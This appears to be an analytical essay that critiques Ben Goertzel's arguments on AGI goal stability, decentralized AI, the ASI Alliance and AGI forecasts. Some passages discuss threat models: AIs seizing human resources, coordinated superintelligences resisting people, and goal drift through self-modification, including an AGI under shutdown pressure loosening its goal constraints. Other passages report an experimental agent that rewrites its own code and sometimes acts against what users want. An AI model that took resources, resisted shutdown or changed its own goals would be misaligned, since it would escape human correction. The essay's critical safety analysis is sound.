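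Even if he is right, this only gives the AIs a reason to cooperate with those who have something useful to offer, and people might not. According to the economic theory of comparative advantage, even if an AI does everything better than a person, both can gain by trading if each specializes in what it does relatively well. But the theory assumes that the stronger party cannot take what the weaker one has. Suppose the land and energy that keep one person alive would let an AI do a thousand times that person's work. The AI would gain far more by taking the land and energy than by trading with the person. Horses worked alongside people for thousands of years, but their numbers fell sharply once engines could do the work more cheaply.

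Cooperation among AIs could even make things worse for people, because a united group is harder to resist than a divided one. Goertzel accepts that a mindplex could be malevolent. When Shapira asked whether its members would care about humans or only need to coexist with one another, Goertzel said that superintelligences will care about humans by default "if we do it right". So human safety depends mostly on the AIs' compassion, not on how efficient cooperation is.

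### Goals that survive self-modification

A compassionate AGI would be able to rewrite its own code, and its goals might change in the process. *Goal stability* means keeping the same goals through such changes. In 2015 Goertzel tended to agree with Bostrom and Yudkowsky that a human-level AGI that started with human-friendly goals would probably end up with different ones if it could modify itself freely. By 2026 he had convinced himself mathematically that a beneficial superintelligence with the right design would probably stay beneficial.

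Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, sets out an argument of this kind. A *metagoal* is a goal about a system's other goals. In the simplest version, the system checks its goals at regular intervals and tries to make each change smaller than the last by a fixed factor *c*, which is less than 1:

d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c · d(G(t), G(t−N))

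G(t) is the system's goals at time t, N is the length of the interval, and d measures how far apart two sets of goals are. If the first change has size 8 and c is 0.5, the next changes are smaller than 4, 2, 1 and so on, and the goals can never move more than 16 from where they began. If c is 0.9, they could move almost 80. So an AGI's goals can become stable far from the ones its builders gave it.

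Goertzel combines this metagoal with the contraction mapping theorem. Suppose a rule always brings any two points closer together by at least a constant factor. By the theorem, repeating the rule leads from every starting point to the same *fixed point*, which the rule does not move. Because random events will keep disturbing a real system, Goertzel applies the theorem to the probabilities of the system's states. He expects its goals to settle into a slight "tremor" rather than stop changing altogether.

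Goertzel only sketches his proofs, and this one has a gap. The metagoal makes one system's changes shrink over time, but the theorem requires systems that start out different to become more alike. A kind AGI and a cruel AGI that never change their goals are both stable, but their goals never become more alike. And if the theorem did apply to all AGIs, the cruel ones would end up with the same goals as the kind ones, which Goertzel says he has not been able to show.

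He described to Shapira an approach that avoids this problem. In it, some designs lie in a *basin of attraction*, a region where a system's goals move toward compassion over time, and engineers should build well inside it. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. A deviation of 0 means perfectly compassionate goals, and each self-modification squares the deviation, so the edge of the basin is at 1.

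| Self-modifications | System A | System B | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 2.07 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 4.30 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 1.17 | 18.49 |

Systems A and B are inside the basin, so their deviations shrink toward 0, while those of C and D grow without limit. But B and C still look much alike after three self-modifications, so engineers who slightly misjudged the basin's edge might not notice until the system had changed itself several times. They would also need a way to measure the deviation, and nobody has a reliable one for an AGI's values.

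In the 2024 paper, Goertzel lists seven ways his argument could fail. For example, the metagoal might have too little influence, or rare disasters might outweigh the usual shrinking. The distance measure could miss something important, so that a system looked stable while drifting in some other way. A system might also gradually work around its metagoal as it modifies itself. Goertzel rejects unchangeable code for much the same reason, because the adaptable parts of a system often work around the rigid parts. He hopes to do better by building metagoals into the system's whole way of thinking, but claims only that they would improve the odds.

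The paper also covers *moderated goal evolution*, in which an AGI's goals can keep changing but only at a limited pace. Such an AGI could still drift slowly to almost any goals. Goertzel suggests combining the two approaches, but would let a system that saw no way to survive or grow under either set both aside and modify itself more adventurously. An AGI that people were trying to shut down might be in that position, and those people would strongly want its goals to stay the same.

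Goertzel told Shapira that he has no comparable proof for an AGI that is only just human-level. A superintelligence could simulate a change to its code before making it, but a human-level system cannot model itself and the world nearly as well. His team's experimental agents sometimes disable themselves by rewriting their own code, so they now try changes on a clone first. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) includes a similar shrinking condition for chat agents, to stop small disturbances from growing into large changes in behaviour. These experiments are sensible but far from a proof about AGI.

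The missing proof concerns the stage that worries Goertzel most, before an AGI becomes superintelligent. His argument applies only after that stage, so the AGI's good values would have to survive until then. If they went wrong earlier, goal stability could preserve the bad values instead.

### "π percent"

Shapira asked Goertzel for his *P(doom)*, the probability he gives to AI causing a catastrophe. Goertzel answered "π percent", because he sees no rational way to estimate the real figure and π is a nice number. But he said a 0.0001 percent chance of human civilization going catastrophically wrong by 2100 felt too low, given existing nuclear weapons. He added that calculating the probability would not change what he does.

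Goertzel's choices depend on a comparison of risks, even if it is reasonable to distrust precise numbers for them. Shapira asked him whether he would turn up an imaginary dial that made every AI research breakthrough arrive in half the time. Goertzel said he would, because he thinks his own group can reach AGI first and would still do so if everyone sped up.

If survival is the priority, hurrying to build AGI makes sense only if waiting is more dangerous. Suppose that ten years without AGI carry a 2 percent risk of extinction from other causes. If ten more years of safety research would cut the risk from AGI from 10 percent to 5, waiting is safer, because its total risk is about 7 percent rather than 10. If the research would only cut the risk from 3 percent to 2, hurrying is safer, because waiting carries a total risk of about 4 percent rather than 3. Goertzel needs a reason to think the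 world is more like the second case, though he doesn't need exact figures. His difficulty in proving anything about early AGI suggests that more research could help a lot, which favours the first case.

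## SingularityNET and the case for decentralized AI

Goertzel would speed up AI research partly because he expects his own group to reach AGI first, and much of his optimism depends on which group gets there first. He told Shapira he worries that the creators of the first AGI will think about their own wealth and power rather than the good of all sentient beings. His remedy is *decentralized* AI, which runs on many people's computers and has no central owner or controller. He has wanted to build AI this way since the early days of the web, long before he had a company that sold it.

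### The period between AGI and superintelligence

Goertzel expects the greatest danger to come after the first human-level AGI but before superintelligence, when many people would be trying to use the machines for their own ends. He gave the example of one AI under Donald Trump and another under Xi Jinping, each forced to modify itself faster than the other. A sensible AGI would test changes to itself before adopting them, but a side that stopped to test might lose the race. Goertzel also has no proof that an AGI's goals would stay stable during this stage.

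In his 2025 essay, Goertzel also warned that during the same period automation could destroy jobs faster than new ones appear, and that countries too poor to pay a basic income could face terrorism and "fascist crackdowns". Decentralized AI would help less with job losses than with the arms race, since sharing control of a machine does not give anyone an income.

He told Shapira that a benevolent world government setting the pace of AGI is a pleasant idea for science fiction. He therefore sees two realistic options. Either groups in every country have their own human-level AGI, or a few national leaders each control a powerful one. He fears the second more. But states could also agree on limits and inspections without forming a world government, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for nuclear weapons.

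Goertzel also argued for decentralization in 2025 on the grounds that an AGI is far less likely to have narrow, destructive goals if thousands or millions of people with different interests build and govern it. A large and varied group would find it hard to agree on a goal like a company's profit or an army's victory. If the code is open, outsiders might also notice someone adding such a goal. The argument is plausible if the contributors have real power and the goals are visible in the code. Goertzel doesn't think decentralization is enough by itself, and told Shapira that "there can be bad decentralized things".

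### The network and the software

SingularityNET, which Goertzel founded in 2017, is a network where developers offer AI services and customers pay for them in digital tokens. A *blockchain*, a record that many computers keep jointly, tracks who owns the tokens. In 2024 SingularityNET agreed to merge its token with those of Fetch.ai, which makes software agents, and Ocean Protocol, which works on data sharing, and the three formed the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance. The merged token trades as FET, though people also call it ASI.

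Hyperon is the software that Goertzel hopes will become intelligent. Its programs are written in MeTTa, a language his team designed so that programs can rewrite themselves. The alliance is also building a blockchain called ASI:Chain, whose contracts use a version of MeTTa, so AI systems and the code that handles their payments would share a language. Goertzel told UX Magazine that the chain is an attempt to do decentralized AI properly, after he and his colleagues had been "too ignorant" to do so in 2017.

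His group is also trying to change how neural networks learn. Developers usually train a whole network at once using backpropagation, then freeze it. An alternative, *predictive coding*, can update parts of the network separately, so a system might keep learning while people use it. Goertzel said on Digital Disruption that nobody had yet made this work at a huge scale.

The newest organization, OpenBGI, would use this technology to build products for businesses. It has for-profit and nonprofit parts, and Goertzel wants the agreements between them to stop the business from overpowering the nonprofit once AGI arrives. He doesn't expect to raise as much money as OpenAI or Anthropic, so he hopes to attract volunteer programmers, as the free operating system Linux did, and to use the processors in people's phones and laptops. Those processors could work for many small agents, but they are poorly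 suited to training a large neural network together, because the chips have to exchange data much faster than home internet connections allow.

### A paid request

Suppose a biologist pays $500 a month for an OpenBGI research assistant, which is the price Goertzel used as an example. She asks which existing drugs might slow muscle loss in old age. Under Goertzel's plan, her request might go like this:

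1. She pays in dollars, and the system converts the money to tokens.
2. The assistant, running largely on ASI:Chain, pays a second agent to search the medical literature.
3. The search agent pays a third agent to check the statistics in the studies it finds.
4. The results come back to the assistant, which writes her answer.

The biologist would see only a subscription and an answer. The agents could have different owners, so no company would need to own the whole system. But whoever ran the assistant would choose which agents it hired, and could favour their own. The agents could also pay one another in digital dollars, so an economy like this could grow without making the alliance's token valuable.

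Goertzel is right that few people took the idea of agents paying agents seriously in 2017 and that many do now, but the alliance's version was still at an early stage in 2026. In *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, Dey and Viradecha (2026) tested Agentverse, Fetch.ai's platform for agents. Agentverse documented about 204 endpoints (addresses where other programs can request a function), but some did not work. Dey and Viradecha concluded that the platform's team had described more than it had built. According to Hayes (2026), in *Beyond the Token Merger*, they also found only about 36,000 active agents, while Fetch.ai had advertised nearly 3 million. An AI may have written Hayes's article, so its figures may be unreliable.

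### OmegaClaw's failures

OmegaClaw is an experimental agent that Patrick Hammer of SingularityNET built at Goertzel's suggestion. It resembles OpenClaw, a program that runs a language model in a loop and lets it act on the internet. OmegaClaw adds a symbolic memory of its conversations, actions and earlier states. When a user suggests an improvement to its memory or reasoning, it can rewrite its own code during the conversation.

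Goertzel told Shapira that the agent sometimes misunderstands what people want and does something else. It also sometimes disables itself when it rewrites its code, so the team moved its trial changes from the running system to a clone.

Testing a change on a clone is a good way to catch crashes. But a change that made the agent slightly less honest without breaking it would pass unless the team tested for honesty. A short trial would also miss effects that appear only after weeks of use. In May 2026 OmegaClaw did not yet have the compassionate goal system that Goertzel planned to add by the end of the summer, so these failures are not evidence against that design.

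Goertzel thinks OmegaClaw is too weak to be dangerous. But he said this kind of system is much less interesting without the internet, because it uses the internet to find new premises for its reasoning. If that stays true of stronger versions, developers will be tempted to give them internet access before anyone knows they are safe.

### The position in late 2026

Datawallet's *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (ASI)* lists three current members: Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and CUDOS, which supplies computing power. Ocean Protocol left in October 2025. Hayes reports that Ocean complained of pressure to convert its treasury into FET and called the alliance's governance slow and "administratively heavy", which Fetch.ai and SingularityNET disputed.

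The two sides also argued over money. Unchained's *Ocean Protocol accused of dumping $120 million in Fetch.ai tokens* reports that the blockchain firm Bubblemaps found Ocean had converted its own tokens into about 286 million FET. Nearly 270 million of these then went to an exchange or a private dealer. Humayun Sheikh, the head of Fetch.ai, accused Ocean of making unauthorized transfers. According to TodayOnChain, Ocean called his claims libelous and replied that an independent trust held the tokens and had no obligation to the alliance.

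The alliance's tokens were worth about $290 million in total on 27 November 2026, according to InsideBitcoins' *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (FET) Price, Chart & Market Cap*. That was down from $541 million when Goertzel debated Shapira six months earlier, and the token's price was 96 percent below its peak. Token prices are a bad measure of research quality, but SingularityNET reserved tokens to pay developers, so a lower price means it can afford less work.

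ASI:Chain is late by Goertzel's earlier timetable. The alliance opened a developer version in November 2025 (ASI Alliance, *ASI:Chain DevNet Launches With New Infrastructure for Autonomous Agents*, 2025). Goertzel told UX Magazine to expect a public test version in early 2026, but Hayes found the chain still at the developer stage in late July 2026. Goertzel had promised Shapira a launch around the end of 2026, while Datawallet gives late 2026 or early 2027. The full chain does not seem to have launched by early December.

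The ASI Alliance unveiled the first alpha version of Hyperon together with the developer chain. Hyperon therefore exists, but there is much less evidence of what it can do. On Digital Disruption, Goertzel said that the wider community of alternative AGI researchers had no "amazing product use cases", only small demonstrations, including one in which his own team's logic engine proposed new hypotheses in biology. He told Shapira that OmegaClaw's strengths might not show up on benchmarks, and that ChatGPT was not the best on benchmarks either when it came out. But ChatGPT quickly attracted millions of users, and OmegaClaw will need some comparable evidence of its strengths.

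### Does owning tokens spread control?

SingularityNET's chief executive told DL Research that ASI:Chain's safeguards would include delays on changes, ways to check what code will do before it runs, and "democratic" voting by *delegated proof of stake*. In this system, people commit tokens to the operators who validate transactions, and operators with more tokens behind them have more influence. Because votes are counted by token, a rich person can have millions of votes.

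Hayes reports that holders had committed about 557 million FET on the existing network. Matching that would cost about $70 million at the late-November price, although such a large purchase would push the price up. Large AI companies could easily afford it. If committed in the same way, Ocean's 286 million FET would have carried about a third of the votes. Goertzel could reply that people who disliked a takeover could copy the open code and start another network. That is a real protection, but they would need to bring enough computers and users with them.

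A few people also ran the alliance from the start. Yellow's *What caused the Fetch.ai Ocean Protocol dispute* describes a governing council of four, with Goertzel as chief executive, Sheikh as chairman and two members from Ocean.

A theft in September 2026 exposed another weakness. Toon (2026) reported in *$2M stolen in triple attack on Fetch.ai, NuNet, and SingularityNET* that the thief attacked the *bridges* that move tokens between blockchains, using keys from the alliance's own ecosystem. The thief took 8.7 million FET and created 900 million of SingularityNET's older AGIX tokens, along with large amounts of three other tokens. The profit was only about $2.25 million, partly because hardly anyone would buy the counterfeit tokens. Analysts at Bitquery warned that most of the signing keys remained unchanged after the theft.

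Although the records were on many computers, anyone with the right keys could create hundreds of millions of tokens. If tokens carried votes over an AGI, a thief with stolen keys might be able to create votes too. Centralized companies also lose money to thieves, so the theft is not an argument against decentralization in general.

### Would many powerful systems keep one another in check?

Shapira told Goertzel he could not see how a balance would hold among many groups with superhuman AI. Goertzel's main answer was that superintelligences would coordinate as a mindplex. That answer doesn't address the period Goertzel fears most, before any superintelligences exist.

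A balance also requires that no group gets too far ahead. Suppose one group has a three-month lead. If AI's abilities double every year, the group's AI is about 19 percent more capable than its nearest rival. If they double every two weeks, it is about 90 times more capable. Goertzel expects progress to speed up sharply after AGI, so a balance would be hardest to keep when he most wants one. Sharing every improvement immediately would help, but groups with more computers would still have an advantage. And if each group wants its own AGI to win, decentralization adds competitors to the race.

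Some evidence about weaker systems came in November 2026, when the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026), attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models. Open models clearly help attackers, but keeping models closed would not have stopped all of them. The agency also said the attacks were not novel and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Defenders can apparently still cope with such attacks, but an AGI could invent ones that no existing practice would stop.

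Goertzel replies that concentrated power is worse. He wrote in 2025 that fear of AGI could drive its development underground, to the least scrupulous people, or lead to regulation that "hands control to a small elite". This argument is serious because a country can recover from a wave of cyberattacks, while a dictator with an obedient AGI might never lose power. But people could not undo an engineered pandemic either, and open AGI would let many more people try to start one. Whether decentralization is safer depends on which disaster is more likely, and Goertzel has not shown that dictatorship is.

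### The comparison with open-source software

Goertzel also argued in 2025 that decentralized AI is safer for reasons similar to those that often make open-source software safer. Anyone can read open-source code and look for mistakes, though some can still go unnoticed. The Heartbleed flaw was in OpenSSL, open-source code that much of the web used for encryption, for about two years before anyone reported it. But once someone finds a flaw, programmers can usually fix it quickly, and users install the fix to stay safe.

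Both steps are harder with AI. Even if developers publish every number in a neural network, no one can read its goals from them. Hyperon might do better because its symbolic rules are easier to read. But when developers release a fix, someone using an AI to plan an attack would keep the dangerous version.

### Goertzel's stake

Goertzel has a lot to gain if people accept the case for decentralization. He founded SingularityNET, helped lead the alliance and is raising money for OpenBGI, which would pay to use SingularityNET's infrastructure. More demand for decentralized AI would probably raise the token's price too.

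None of this makes his arguments wrong, and he believed in decentralized AI years before he had a token to sell. Outsiders can judge his arguments about open code or concentrated power for themselves. His stake matters more for claims they can't check, such as his belief that his group will reach AGI before the large companies do.

### Forecasts and creativity

Around 2007 Goertzel gave talks titled "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try". AGI did not arrive by 2017. He told Shapira that humanity had not really tried until ChatGPT led companies and governments to spend heavily, and Shapira accepted this. The defence is fair, but if nobody met the condition, the forecast was never tested. Ten years from ChatGPT's release in late 2022 is 2032, also the late date Goertzel mentioned to Shapira.

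Goertzel's main estimate is still Kurzweil's 2029, give or take a few years. That date looks much more plausible than it once did. Shapira expected AGI around 2050 until a few years ago, and noted that forecasters had since moved close to Kurzweil's date. However, Kurzweil deserves most of the credit for the date, and the prediction has yet to be tested.

Goertzel's view of language models has held up less well. He told Shapira in May 2026 that they are "derivative" and recombine their training material "in a shallow way". He told UX Magazine that tests based on human jobs leave out the 1 percent of human activity that advances science, culture and technology.

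Within months, AI was doing some of that 1 percent. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The result also settled two other central conjectures in analysis. That month, Anthropic announced in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model had, without human input, found the core of an algorithm. The algorithm refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which many results in computer science had depended.

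This is hard to call shallow recombination. Goertzel could point out that the best systems often work with proof checkers and other tools, so they are no longer just language models. But a proof checker can only reject bad ideas, so something else still has to produce the good ones. He could also argue that solving a famous problem takes less creativity than inventing a new field or kind of music. The proofs do not settle that question, and he may be right.

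They also do not show whether Hyperon will work. It could be a good design even if language models are more creative than Goertzel expected, and they may still need something like the continual learning he wants to add. But he has argued for a different architecture partly on the grounds that language models lack creativity, and that argument is now much weaker. He would need results from Hyperon itself to make up for it.

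Goertzel told UX Magazine that large technology companies were still building the big models, and the 2026 proofs came from companies with far more money than his. If one of them reaches AGI first, SingularityNET could at most host whatever that company chose to release.
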